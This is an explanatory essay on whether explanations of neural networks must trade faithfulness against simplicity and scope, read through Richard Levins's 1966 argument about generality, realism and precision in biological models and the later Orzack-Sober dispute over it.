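# Is there a genuine tradeoff between faithfulness, simplicity and scope in explaining AI systems?

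## Faithfulness, simplicity and scope defined

An explanation of an AI system is a simplified account of how a neural network produces its outputs, which a researcher can check against the network. People who write such explanations want them to be true to the network (faithfulness), short enough for a person to follow (simplicity) and valid for many inputs (scope). It is hard to achieve all three at once, and the question is whether it is impossible and, if so, why. A similar question arose earlier in biology. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins argued that no model of a complex system can be general, realistic and precise at once, and philosophers of biology have disputed the claim since.

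The answer matters to anyone who has to judge whether an AI system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If that evidence includes an explanation of the network, a reviewer needs to know how well the explanation matches the network, whether anyone can follow it and which inputs it holds for. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that the usual divide-and-conquer approach fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding. If faithfulness, simplicity and scope exclude one another, no single explanation can provide it, and a safety case would have to rely on many small explanations or none.

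### What there is to explain

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs on the training examples are roughly right. After that the weights stay fixed, but the numbers that the units pass on, called activations, change with each input.

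*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the field that tries to work out the internal mechanisms of networks. It finds the field's position peculiar because researchers know every weight, can observe every activation exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the system. Much of the difficulty is size. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* puts the weights of an advanced model in the terabytes, more than a billion times the size of a one-paragraph explanation, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the article argues, the model itself could perhaps have been far smaller. This is a fair argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is much weaker against a short explanation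 of one thing the model does, since most of those terabytes may serve other purposes.

Researchers therefore look for units larger than a weight. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that they give a human-readable meaning. For example, one network trained only to label photographs had features for windows, wheels and car bodies, which helped it detect cars. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose carries out one task; here it would be the window, wheel and body detectors and their connections to the car detector. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes features from components such as single units, which are part of the architecture. A feature is a hypothesis about a variable that the network uses, and it may be spread over many units. In the simplest case it is a direction *v* in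 the space of activations *r*, and its strength on a given input is the inner product ⟨*v*, *r*⟩. Zhao's definition of a circuit requires that the values in the circuit suffice to reproduce the behaviour under specified interventions, in which a researcher overwrites some activations and observes the output.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it matches the network's outputs, and mechanistically faithful if it also matches the internal steps that produce them. An explanation can be behaviourally faithful without being mechanistically faithful, because different procedures can give the same answer. For example, if one pupil works out 25 × 16 by long multiplication and another turns it into 100 × 4, a teacher can't tell from their answers which method each used.

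Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mechanistic faithfulness "explanatory faithfulness" and define it layer by layer. Their definition applies to an explanation *E* that is detailed enough to run, so that it predicts values *s*ᵢ for each layer *i* of a network *M*. *E* is explanatorily faithful to *M* over a distribution of inputs *D* to the extent that the values *s*ᵢ closely match the activations *x*ᵢ that *M* produces on inputs from *D*. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the final outputs match. Explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree and is always relative to a set of inputs, so a full statement of it must include a scope.

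Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the word "closely" doesn't specify how close the match must be. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose the metric. A person who wants guarantees about a critical system needs a closer match than a person who wants to steer a model roughly.

The definition also presupposes that the network contains one thing for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "ur-explanation", the idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. They argue for it using the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Networks predict new cases so well, they say, that it would be a miracle if their internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. This seems a better argument for the existence of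 some structure than for a single correct account of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also report, in *Evaluating Explanations*, that two research groups studying the same algorithmic task gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. One group may just have been wrong, but nobody can check the ur-explanation to find out which, so in practice researchers have to rely on predictions and interventions.

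A complete record of the operations a network performs to get from an input *x* to its output *f*(*x*) = *y* is certain to be a faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation". It is always available, matches the network at every step, and amounts to a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. But it is an enormous list of multiplications, and a reader learns nothing from it about why the network gave that answer. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make the general point that the most faithful explanation is ultimately a complete description of the model, which is too complex for us to understand.

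A test that rewards only faithfulness will accept such explanations. In causal scrubbing, for example, researchers replace the activations that do not matter according to the explanation and check whether the behaviour persists. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, a forum post, objects that this would allow the trivial explanation that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour. That explanation would pass because it leaves no activations to replace.

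### Simplicity

Simplicity is how little a reader must hold in mind to use an explanation. Since that is hard to observe, researchers usually measure a property of the explanation's text or diagram. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three such measures. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down given a body of background theory, and complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it.

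These measures can rank explanations differently, and none is quite what a reader needs. A million digits of pi fill a thick book, but a short program can generate them. Counting entities gives an intricate object and a plain one the same score. A zip file is shorter than the original, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that it is not obvious that it gives anyone more understanding. They consider the proper measure an open question. The choice matters because a claim that greater faithfulness means less simplicity may be true on one measure and false on another.

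They do propose a rough limit on the length of an explanation that a human could understand. The length should grow more slowly than the number of the network's parameters (chiefly its weights), and it should not grow at all with the number of input examples. The first condition is generous, and much looser than the second. An explanation whose length was the square root of the number of parameters would meet it, but for a network with a trillion parameters, that explanation would still have a million parts.

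Schuster and Boge take up a proposal by the computer scientist Anders Søgaard that treats the choice of an explanation as a minimisation problem. In symbols, one looks for the explanation that minimises

*a* × (discrepancy from the network) + *b* × (size of the explanation),

where *a* and *b* express how much each matters. A researcher who is debugging a model will give more importance to the discrepancy. A user deciding whether to trust one prediction will usually be better off with something shorter. Scope has no term of its own in this sum. It comes in only through the choice of inputs on which someone measures the discrepancy, and that choice is easy to leave unstated.

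### Scope

Scope is the range of inputs, tasks and behaviours that an explanation is meant to cover. Zhao insists that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. An explanation of why a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not explain why it answers factual questions, writes code or refuses unsafe requests.

Local explanations are at the narrow end because each covers a single decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warned that they may give false assurance, since they are no evidence that the model overall is trustworthy. Another criticism in the paper was that people who built simplified models of AI systems generally avoided testing them or fully working out where they held. An unstated scope is arguably worse than a narrow one that is stated, because readers who know an explanation's limits know when to stop relying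 on it. The straightforward explanation has the narrowest possible scope, since one trace covers one input. Extending it to all inputs requires running the network on each in turn, a strategy researchers call the brute-force proof.

According to Zhao, an explanation should be faithful to the model's computation, legible enough for humans to inspect and broad enough to transfer across examples, and any two of these are insufficient without the third. A set of features can look clean and meaningful but play no part in producing the behaviour. A faithful circuit can be too large to understand, and a circuit that works on one part of a benchmark can fail elsewhere. Zhao describes a tension among the requirements and treats faithfulness as the one that science cannot give up. Zhao argues that an explanation needs all three, but does not prove that it cannot have all three.

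### An invented example: the refusal rule

As an invented example, suppose a researcher gives a language model 1,000 prompts, and it refuses some and answers the rest. She proposes a one-line rule that the model refuses whenever a prompt mentions a weapon. The rule correctly predicts the model's behaviour on 950 prompts, and most of the errors are among the 200 that are not in English. If she limits the rule to the 800 English prompts, it is right on 796. She could also keep all 1,000 prompts and add forty exceptions, such as "unless the weapon is in a museum", some of which correct more than one error. The longer rule is then right every time.

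So she can choose a short, broad rule with fifty errors, a short rule with four errors that doesn't cover a fifth of the prompts, or a long rule with no errors. A safety reviewer would want to know that 46 of the first rule's fifty errors fall among the 200 prompts in other languages, where it is right only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent overall.

Narrowing the rule kept it short because "English prompts" is only two words. If the 800 prompts had nothing in common, she would have had to list them, and the narrow rule would have been long too. If new exceptions keep turning up at the same rate, the list of forty will grow to 40,000 for a million prompts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule out this kind of growth with the number of inputs. She also can't infer much about the next prompt from a perfect score on the prompts she used to write the exceptions.

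The example does not show that she must choose, because a colleague might think of a better one-line rule. The rule might be that the model refuses whenever a prompt asks how to hurt someone, and the colleague might find it right on 990 of the full 1,000. It would then be more faithful than her first rule, just as short, and just as broad in scope. She has reached the frontier, the set of best available combinations, only when no such improvement is left. From there, she can do better on one aim only by doing worse on another.

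All of these rules describe only the model's outputs. The model might be reacting to a hostile tone that happened to accompany weapons in her prompts, in which case even the rule with a perfect score would misdescribe the mechanism. A friendly question about a weapon could reveal the mistake. Behavioural tests alone give her little reason to extend a rule to prompts unlike those she tried, so a claim of wide scope tends to need some mechanistic support.

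### How the terms compare with Levins's

Levins's three aims were generality (a model applies to many systems), realism (it matches their real causes) and precision (it gives exact results). Schuster and Boge apply Levins to the explanation of AI, but they use his idea that truth lies where independent falsehoods agree. They ask that each explanation method first be consistent with itself, and then that different methods give consistent results. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) discusses the three-way tradeoff, but for AI models as business tools, not for explanations of them. The term-by-term comparison that follows is this report's own.

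Realism is close to faithfulness, especially mechanistic faithfulness, but the two differ in their target. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish reliability, which compares a network's predictions with the world, from faithfulness, which compares an explanation with the network. They argue that even perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness would not show that the network works the way the phenomenon does. A faithful account of a weather-forecasting network is therefore realistic about the network but may be unrealistic about the weather.

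Access to the target also differs. *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology* (2026) shares Levins's assumption that biological systems have far more mechanistic degrees of freedom than anyone can feasibly measure, and finds that this is still true sixty years later. People who have a network's weights do not face that obstacle. If they still face a tradeoff, it must come from something other than missing measurements of the network.

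Generality is close to scope. In the microbiology paper, a model that gives up generality is one that predicts accurately in a narrow range of conditions, much like the refusal rule for English prompts. But Levins was thinking of many separate systems, while all the inputs to one network pass through the same weights. That could make a broad explanation easier to find, depending on how much internal computation different inputs share.

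Precision and simplicity are different properties. "The model refuses 5 per cent of prompts" is precise and simple, "the model tends to refuse violent requests" is simple but vague, and the full trace is precise but complex. Among the terms for explanations, the closest to precision is the tolerance implied by the word "closely", which is how near a prediction must come to count as a match. Levins mentioned that models should be manageable and understandable, but he treated this as a reason why a modeller cannot include everything, not as one of his three aims.

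Hasan and colleagues discuss a triad closer to the one at issue, made up of generality, accuracy and simplicity. They trace it to the psychologist Warren Thorngate, who argued in 1976 that no theory can have all three at once. They also note that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn included accuracy, scope and simplicity among his criteria for choosing theories, and observed that such criteria conflict. Their own example is GPT-4, which was more accurate and more general than a specialised financial model. It remained easy to use because the added complexity sat behind a chat window, and users never had to read the weights. An explanation can't hide its complexity this way, because people have to read the explanation to use it.

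To match Thorngate's terms to Levins's, Hasan and colleagues treat realism and simplicity as opposite ends of a single axis, on which more mechanistic detail means less simplicity. Applied to explanations of networks, this would settle by definition whether faithfulness and simplicity conflict, and it confuses detail with truth. The refusal rule for English prompts has hardly any detail but is almost always right about the outputs, and a detailed account of a mechanism can be entirely false. If faithfulness means how well an explanation matches the network, then how much simplicity must be given up for it depends on the network and the reader. A proof that Levins's three aims conflict would not be enough to establish that amount.

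## Levins's argument of 1966 that models must give something up

Until the 1960s, biologists who modeled populations mostly kept evolution and ecology apart. Population geneticists tracked how common each gene was and held the environment constant. Population ecologists let the environment and the number of animals vary, but treated all members of a species as genetically alike. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed to growing evidence that evolutionary and ecological changes happen on similar timescales. An insect pest, for instance, can evolve resistance to a poison within a few years, while its numbers are still rising and falling. A biologist then has to account for genes, ages, several species and a changing environment at once.

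### Why an exact copy fails

Levins rejects the obvious method of putting everything into the model, which he calls the "naive, brute force approach". A modeller would write perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags, measure hundreds of parameters, solve the equations and compare the numerical predictions with nature. Levins argues that this fails for three reasons. First, there are too many parameters to measure. Some still lack a clear definition, and many would each take a lifetime to measure. Second, nobody can solve the equations by algebra, and even good computers in 1966 could not handle them. Third, even if someone solved them, the answer would consist of "quotients of sums of products of parameters", which would mean nothing to us.

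The measurement problem comes from the number of interactions in nature, or from that number together with the limited time a biologist has to measure them. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of species. Thirty species can affect one another and themselves in 30 × 30 = 900 ways, and if each of those effects also depends on a third species, there are 27,000 numbers to find. The computing problem was largely a limitation of the 1960s, since computers can now step through many systems of equations that can't be solved on paper.

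Faster computers don't remove the problem of meaning, which lies with the reader. *A strategy to what end?* (Hasnes-Beninson, 2024) quotes an archival draft in which Levins complained that computers give numerical solutions to complex problems but usually no understanding of why the system behaves as it does. Levins had no access to a computer when he wrote the 1966 paper, but he also kept computers out of his work until the mid-1970s, long after moving to a university where a close colleague used them.

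For a neural network, only the reader's problem carries over intact, since the full trace of its arithmetic is a brute-force model that works.

Modellers therefore have to simplify, and whether a simplification is legitimate depends partly on what they want to know. Levins gives the example of Haldane, Fisher and Wright, the founders of mathematical population genetics, who all assumed a constant environment although they knew that environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect will lie between the effects of constant selection at those two values, so including the variation would have complicated the mathematics without helping to answer this question. The same assumption would not suit a biologist who asks how species cope with changing environments, because it leaves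 out the changes they want to study.

### Three strategies

In a famous passage, Levins writes that to understand, predict and modify nature, it would be desirable to have manageable models that maximise generality, realism and precision, but that "this cannot be done." He then describes three strategies that biologists had developed, each of which sacrifices generality, realism or precision for the other two.

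Many fishery biologists sacrificed generality. They kept only the parameters that mattered to the short-term behaviour of the organism they studied, measured those fairly accurately, and solved the equations numerically on a computer. This gave them precise, testable predictions, but only for the particular situations they had studied.

Most physicists who moved into population biology sacrificed realism. They worked with equations such as those that the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra devised to account for records of fish catches at three Adriatic ports between 1903 and 1923. As *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* recounts, Volterra reduced the sea to two numbers, *x* small fish and *y* big fish, and reasoned by analogy with the physics of gases. Big fish "collide" with small fish and, with a certain probability, eat them. This gives

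*dx*/*dt* = *ax* − *bxy*
*dy*/*dt* = *exy* − *cy*

where *a* is the growth rate of the prey when there are no predators, *c* is the death rate of the predators when there are no prey, and *b* and *e* convert encounters into prey eaten and predators born. The numbers balance at exactly *x* = *c*/*e* and *y* = *a*/*b*. Suppose fishing now kills both kinds at an extra rate *m*. The balance moves to *x* = (*c* + *m*)/*e* and *y* = (*a* − *m*)/*b*, so there are more prey and fewer predators than before. *Coexisting with large carnivores based on the Volterra principle* proposes using this counterintuitive result in conservation a century later.

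The equations are precise and could describe almost any predator and its prey, but Levins considers them clearly unrealistic. They omit time lags, the animals' physiological state and the effect of crowding on a species' growth, so prey without predators would multiply forever. Their users compared them to the physics of frictionless systems. They hoped that the errors would largely cancel, that small departures from realism would cause only small errors in the conclusions, and that they could use nature's larger departures from the theory to work out what to add next.

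Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur preferred to sacrifice precision. Their models were often graphs, in which they assumed only that a curve rises or falls, bends one way or the other, or lies above some value, without specifying an exact equation. The predictions from such a model are inequalities, for example that species in patchy environments will differ in a certain direction from species in uniform ones. Levins thought this loss of precision was acceptable because biologists ultimately want qualitative results and need numbers mainly to test hypotheses.

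### A theorem that three models share

Even a flexible graphical model contains assumptions that its maker knows to be false, and a result might depend on one of them. Levins compares this with reading a map. Everyone knows that places next to each other on the map are next to each other on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. With a mathematical model, it is not always obvious when one has started to study features of the model that don't correspond to anything in the world.

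His remedy is to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, he calls the result a robust theorem. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example is the theorem that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions (a broad niche) and tend to keep several distinct forms within a population (polymorphism).

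The first model has two environments, say wet and dry. Levins plots each possible form of the organism as a point on a graph, with its fitness (its rate of increase) in the wet on one axis and in the dry on the other. When the environments differ little compared with what one individual can tolerate, the outer edge of the points bulges outwards, and an all-rounder is the best form. When they differ greatly, the edge curves inwards, and the all-rounder does badly in both.

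Some invented numbers illustrate the case of two very different environments. Suppose a wet specialist has fitness 1.8 in the wet and 0.2 in the dry, a dry specialist has the reverse, and an all-rounder has 0.7 in each. Conditions are wet 60 per cent of the time. If every individual wanders through many small wet and dry patches during its life, its fitness is an average, and the wet specialist gets 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.16, more than any mixture of forms. But if whole generations are wet or dry, growth multiplies across generations. The wet specialist's typical growth is then 1.8^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or about 0.75, and it dies out. A population that keeps producing both specialists in equal numbers has a fitness of 1 in every generation and survives. So variety in space favours specialising in the more common environment, while uncertainty over time favours polymorphism.

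Levins's second model replaces the two environments with a continuous range of environments *s*, each occurring with frequency *P*(*s*). It replaces the fixed forms with a fixed total of fitness, *C*, which the population distributes among the environments. If fitness averages over patches, the best plan is to put all of it into the most common environment. If it multiplies over generations, the best plan is *W*(*s*) = *C* · *P*(*s*), which gives each environment a share proportional to its frequency. The logarithm of growth is then log *C* minus the uncertainty of the environment. A more variable environment makes the curve *W*(*s*) flatter and wider, which means the niche is broader.

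The first two models identify the best population without accounting for whether inheritance would allow it. The third therefore includes one gene with two variants, which gives three genotypes. Inheritance limits the possible populations to a curve that runs between the two pure types and bends halfway towards the hybrid. When individuals experience a mixture of patches, both variants persist only if the hybrid is superior on average. When each individual lives in one environment or the other, a mixed population can be best even without that superiority, provided the environment is varied enough.

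The models differ in whether environments are discrete, in the shape of the fitness curve and in whether they include genes. These are the simplifications one would suspect of having produced the result. All three models assume that fitness averages across patches and multiplies across generations, so their agreement cannot test that assumption. Philosophers later disputed whether agreement among false models is evidence of anything.

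### A theorem that one extra term reverses

Levins contrasts this with the proposition that a high natural rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. He says that it follows from the logistic equation, the standard model of growth under limited resources:

*dx*/*dt* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

Here *x* is the population, *r* is its natural rate of increase, and *K*, which varies, is the number the environment can support. The ecologist Egbert Leigh had obtained the same result from a Volterra system of many species with no *K*. The result looks like a robust theorem because two different models lead to it.

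But both results come from an accident of how the equations use *r*. A high *r* makes a small population climb towards *K* faster, as it should. It also makes a population that has overshot *K* crash faster, which nobody intended in defining *r*. Whether that happens in nature depends on how the animals use their resources.

The result is also easy to reverse. Suppose outside predators remove a fixed proportion *p* of the population, so that the right-hand side gains a term −*px*. For constant *K*, setting growth to zero gives

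*r*(1 − *x*/*K*) = *p*, and hence *x* = *K*(1 − *p*/*r*).

With *K* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.2, the population settles at 600 if *r* = 0.5 and at 800 if *r* = 1. A higher rate of increase now means a larger population. Levins concludes that the theorem is fragile and that biologists cannot assert it as a fact.

It may be even weaker than he thought. He does not print the derivation, and a simple case gives the opposite result even without predators. If *K* alternates between 500 and 1,500 for equal periods, a population with a very high *r* follows *K* and averages about 1,000, while one with a very low *r* stays near 750, where its slow gains and losses balance.

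Counting how many methods agree can be a misleading way to check an explanation. In this example, Leigh's model and the logistic equation look different but share the feature that, on Levins's account, produces the result.

### Sufficient parameters

Simplifying also means replacing many quantities with a few. All the physiological interactions of an organism's genes, for example, enter population genetics only as "fitness". Levins calls such higher-level quantities sufficient parameters, by analogy with the sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on the number being estimated. To estimate how biased a coin is, for instance, one needs the number of heads but not their order. Levins's version is looser, in that sufficient parameters are far fewer than the quantities they replace and together contain most of the important information about events at their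 own level, such as that of the ecological community.

Some of Levins's sufficient parameters emerge from the mathematics and have no obvious meaning at first. Others make a vague idea exact, and there may be more than one good way to do so. For example, Levins wanted a measure of niche breadth, *B*, that equals *N* for a species using *N* resources equally. Two formulas meet his requirements, log *B* = −Σ *p* log *p* and 1/*B* = Σ *p*², where *p* is the share of the species found on each resource. A species that is 90 per cent on one resource and 10 per cent on another has a breadth of 1.38 by the first formula and 1.22 by the second.

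The two measures can also rank niches differently by breadth. In Levins's data on Puerto Rican fruit flies, *Drosophila melanogaster* scores higher than an unnamed species on the first measure (14.4 to 13.9) but lower on the second (10.5 to 12.0). He held that neither measure is the true one and recommended reporting both. Researchers are in much the same position with the rival measures of an explanation's simplicity.

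Uncertainty is a sufficient parameter in the theorem on niches. Variation over time, patchiness and low productivity can all broaden a niche by making the environment more uncertain, so one theorem can cover all three. But a biologist who knows only that an environment is uncertain can't tell whether it is variable, patchy or unproductive, because different causes can produce the same level of uncertainty. To find out, she needs further models that connect uncertainty to the details of a particular environment and species.

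This loss is one of three kinds of imprecision that Levins finds in general models. The other two are deliberate vagueness about the exact form of the equations and the omission of factors that have small effects, or that have large effects but only in rare cases. An ecologist interested in broad trends can often accept missing a rare, large effect, but a reviewer who must decide whether an AI system is safe may be concerned mainly with such effects.

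### Clusters of models

Levins judges a model by whether it generates good, testable hypotheses about important problems, not by whether it is true, since every model leaves out a great deal. He expects scientists to outgrow a model when their problems change. He says a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models and describes three ways the models can be related.

Alternative models simplify the same phenomena in different ways, as the three niche models do, and together they yield robust theorems. Complementary models deal with different aspects of one problem, and their results may partly overlap. Nested models work at different levels, and each explains the sufficient parameters that the model above it takes as given. For instance, a model of which species can coexist might start from the breadth of their niches, while a model beneath it derives that breadth from the uncertainty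 of the environment.

These relations matter for a patchwork of explanations of a neural network because each serves a different purpose. Ten alternative accounts of how a model refuses harmful requests may increase confidence in what they agree on, but they leave its behaviour on every other task unexplained. Researchers need complementary accounts to widen the scope, and nested accounts to connect a readable summary with the network's arithmetic. If the accounts are nested, somebody also has to check that the results of the lower one match the assumptions of the upper one.

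### What Levins left unproved

Levins's paper had more than 2,800 citations on Google Scholar by October 2024, according to Hasnes-Beninson, but it offers very little argument for its best-known claim and defines none of the three aims. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins explained that he had given no supporting argument for the impossibility of maximising all three, or for the value of agreement among models, because both had seemed to him "obvious to the point of triviality". He added that he had never denied that a modeller could improve all three aims together, and that he had not meant his list of strategies to be complete. The list omits, for example, any strategy that gives up two aims for the sake of the third.

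Levins comes closest to an argument in the 1966 paper when he describes why the brute-force model fails. Its failure shows that a one-to-one copy of nature would be useless. To conclude that every manageable model must fall short on generality, realism or precision, he would also need the premise that only such a copy could be best on all three, and he never argues for it.

Hasnes-Beninson reads Levins as claiming only that a model that maximized all three aims would be unmanageable. On this reading, the aims compete because a person must always be able to understand the model. The last paragraph of Levins's paper partly supports this. Levins traces the need for many models to the conflict between a complex nature and "a mind that can only cope with few variables at a time". But he also lists the "contradictory desiderata of generality, realism, and precision" as a further source of conflict,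 which suggests that the aims would conflict regardless of who had to understand the model.

The two readings have different consequences for neural networks. If the limit is the reader's, better notation, tools or training might raise it, but they would not remove a contradiction among the aims themselves. Levins also did not specify how many variables count as "few", so the paper gives no way to tell how large a model can grow before it becomes unmanageable.

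## The dispute of 1993 to 2006 over whether the tradeoff is necessary

According to Orzack and McLoone's *Modeling in Biology* (2019), critical study of Levins's claim began only in 1993, when the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober published *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. They supplied the definitions that Levins had left out, then described a model that improved on another without any loss. In 1964, two years before Levins's paper, the ecologist Crawford Holling had similarly thought that a modeller could improve a model on any two of the three aims without making it worse on the third.

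### A counterexample from population growth

Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, quotes Orzack and Sober's definitions of generality, realism and precision. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real-world systems. It is more realistic if it includes more independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it generates point predictions, which are single numbers rather than ranges or directions. Precision, unlike generality and realism, is therefore not a matter of degree.

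Their counterexample starts from the simplest equation for a growing population,

*dN*/*dt* = *rN*,

where *N* is the number of individuals and *r* is their rate of increase. They compared it with

*dN*/*dt* = *rN* + *αN*².

The extra term represents crowding. If *α* is negative, growth slows as the population rises. With *r* = 0.5 and *α* = −0.0005, for example, growth stops at 1,000 individuals. If *α* is zero, the extra term disappears, leaving the shorter equation. The longer equation is therefore at least as general, since it applies to every population the shorter one describes and to crowded populations as well. It is more realistic because it includes one more factor. It is no less precise, since either equation gives an exact prediction once the coefficients and the starting population are filled in.

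On these definitions the counterexample works, and it refutes the claim that a gain in one aim always requires a loss in another. But it does not show that one model could be best on all three. A modeller could keep adding terms for predators, disease, weather and so on, each with a coefficient that may be zero, until her equation was as general and realistic as possible. The equation would predict no particular numbers until she filled in the coefficients for one population of cod, and then it would no longer apply to herring.

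Orzack and Sober had noticed that assigning numerical values to a model's coefficients makes the model less general, but Levins reports that they called this observation trivial. Even if it is trivial, it means that generality and precision conflict under Orzack and Sober's own definitions. The conflict would disappear only if every population had the same coefficients, as every electron has the same charge. So how much generality a modeller loses by being precise depends on how much the systems differ.

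### Levins's diagram of possible models

Levins replied in the same year that the counterexample did not address his claim, which was that nobody could maximise generality, realism and precision at once. He thought it would be absurd to say that the three could never increase together, because anyone can make a model worse in all three respects and then undo the change.

He illustrated this with a diagram whose axes measure two of the aims, say generality and realism. Every model available at a given time is a point in a region that starts at the origin. A poor model, B, lies near the origin, and almost any change improves it on both aims. A better model, B′, lies closer to the boundary. It can still improve a little on both aims together, or a lot on one at the expense of the other. At a point A on the boundary, any gain on one aim is a loss on the other, so no other point on the boundary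 is better or worse than A on both. Orzack and Sober's example is then a move from B or B′, where the diagram allows both aims to improve together.

If the region were a rectangle, its top right corner would be a single best model and there would be no tradeoff. Levins drew this case too, and said that anyone who believed population biology was like that had the burden of proving it. He gave two reasons to doubt it. One is that, mathematically, a maximum under constraints can't be higher than a maximum without them, and is usually lower. The other is that modellers stop adding terms to their equations, which would be strange if more terms always helped with all three aims.

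Neither reason settles the matter. The mathematical fact supports a necessary tradeoff only if the aims are shown to constrain one another, which was the point in dispute. Modellers may stop adding terms because they run out of data, money or patience. In that case generality and realism would both conflict with manageability, which Levins mentions as a further axis but does not draw, and they might not conflict with each other. The boundary would then move outwards as measurement and computing became cheaper. His diagram allows for this because it shows only the models possible at a particular time.

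### Which definitions hold up

Levins also rejected the definitions, beginning with the use of zero to make one model a special case of another. In mathematics zero is just another number, but he argued that in biology the absence of predators is not a special kind of predation. A tiny effect can differ greatly from none. With *r* = 0.5 and *α* = −0.0000005, the population stops growing at a million, but with *α* = 0 it never stops. Biologists therefore test whether *α* differs from zero, not whether it differs from −0.017. Every factor they add is also something they must look for, think about and perhaps exclude by experiment.

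All this is true, but it does not make the longer equation apply to fewer populations. If generality is the number of systems a model covers, Orzack and Sober are right about it. Levins is describing how hard it is for a biologist to use such a general model. The explanation that every part of a neural network is relevant to everything it does is hard to use in the same way, since it covers all cases but leaves the reader to work out what each part does.

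Orzack and Sober's definition of realism is weaker, because adding an independent variable is only one way to make a model more realistic. Levins listed four others, which have different effects on the remaining aims.

| Change that usually adds realism | Example | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that affect one another | The predators and the food of the species studied | Unclear | Unclear |
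| Add a link between variables already in the model | Abundant plants attract the predators of the animals that eat them | Falls | Unclear |
| Relax a simplifying assumption | Selection no longer has to be constant | Rises | Falls |
| Restrict the model to fewer cases | Bacteria in one phase of growth | Falls | Rises |

The bacteria example shows that a model can become more realistic without any change to its equation. The equation *dN*/*dt* = *rN* fails as a general description of population growth. A bacterium that divided every twenty minutes would have about 5 × 10²¹ descendants after a day, weighing thousands of tonnes. But bacteria in a fresh culture do grow at a constant rate for a time, and bacteriologists use the equation for that phase alone, to tell species apart. They give up generality and gain realism and precision. Orzack and Sober's definition doesn't count this as a gain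 in realism, because the number of variables stays the same. The refusal rule improved in the same way, becoming accurate when its author limited it to English prompts.

More detail can even make a model less realistic. Levins gives the example of a model in which plant growth depends on "nutrients", which is vague but true. If a modeller replaces this variable with zinc and magnesium, a reader will take those two to be the nutrients that matter. The new model leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, which the word "nutrients" covered. A simple count of variables would still rank it as more realistic.

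Orzack and Sober could repair their definition by comparing two models only when one contains all the variables of the other. The nutrient models would then be unranked, which is better than being ranked wrongly. The example also applies to explanations of networks. If a network uses twenty features that respond to danger, "the model responds to signs of danger" may be truer than a list of two of them.

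Levins's own account of realism has a different problem. He holds that a model is more realistic the more closely its assumptions match the processes and level of detail under study, so its realism changes with the question. Constant selection was realistic enough for studying whether weak selection can change a population. When geneticists asked whether a changing environment could cause a population to lose genetic variety, they needed selection that varied at random from one generation to the next. That model became unrealistic when they asked whether populations can improve by responding to selection, because a population can track its environment only if conditions in one generation resemble those in the next. Levins concludes that nobody can rank models for realism apart from a particular question. Yet his diagram has realism as an axis, which requires a ranking. The two are consistent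 only if each diagram is for one question at one time.

Levins has the better definition of precision, which he treats as the degree to which a modeller has specified the model. A chart of what flows into what is less precise than an equation with letters for coefficients, which is less precise than one with numbers for coefficients. Under the all-or-nothing definition, "between 900 and 1,100 fish" and "some fish" are equally imprecise.

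The same definition also undervalues models that contain no numbers. Justus (2005), in *Qualitative Scientific Modeling and Loop Analysis*, defends such models against Orzack and Sober, who had argued that qualitative modelling was conceptually and methodologically problematic. Loop analysis, a method Levins developed, can work from only the signs of the effects that species have on one another. If prey limit their own growth, predators reduce the prey and prey increase the predators, then the two populations will return to their balance after a small disturbance, whatever the sizes of these effects. The signs alone are enough to reach this exact conclusion about stability.

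### A limit of models or of modellers

Orzack and Sober treated the tradeoff as a claim about the formal properties of models. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, argues that this misreads Levins. On his reading, Levins made the pragmatic claim that biologists must give something up because the systems are complex and their own abilities are severely limited. A model that did best on all three aims would be as unmanageable as the brute-force model that Levins had rejected, and so of no use to a biologist. Any useful model therefore falls short on at least one aim. A pair of equations in which one contains the other does not refute this argument.

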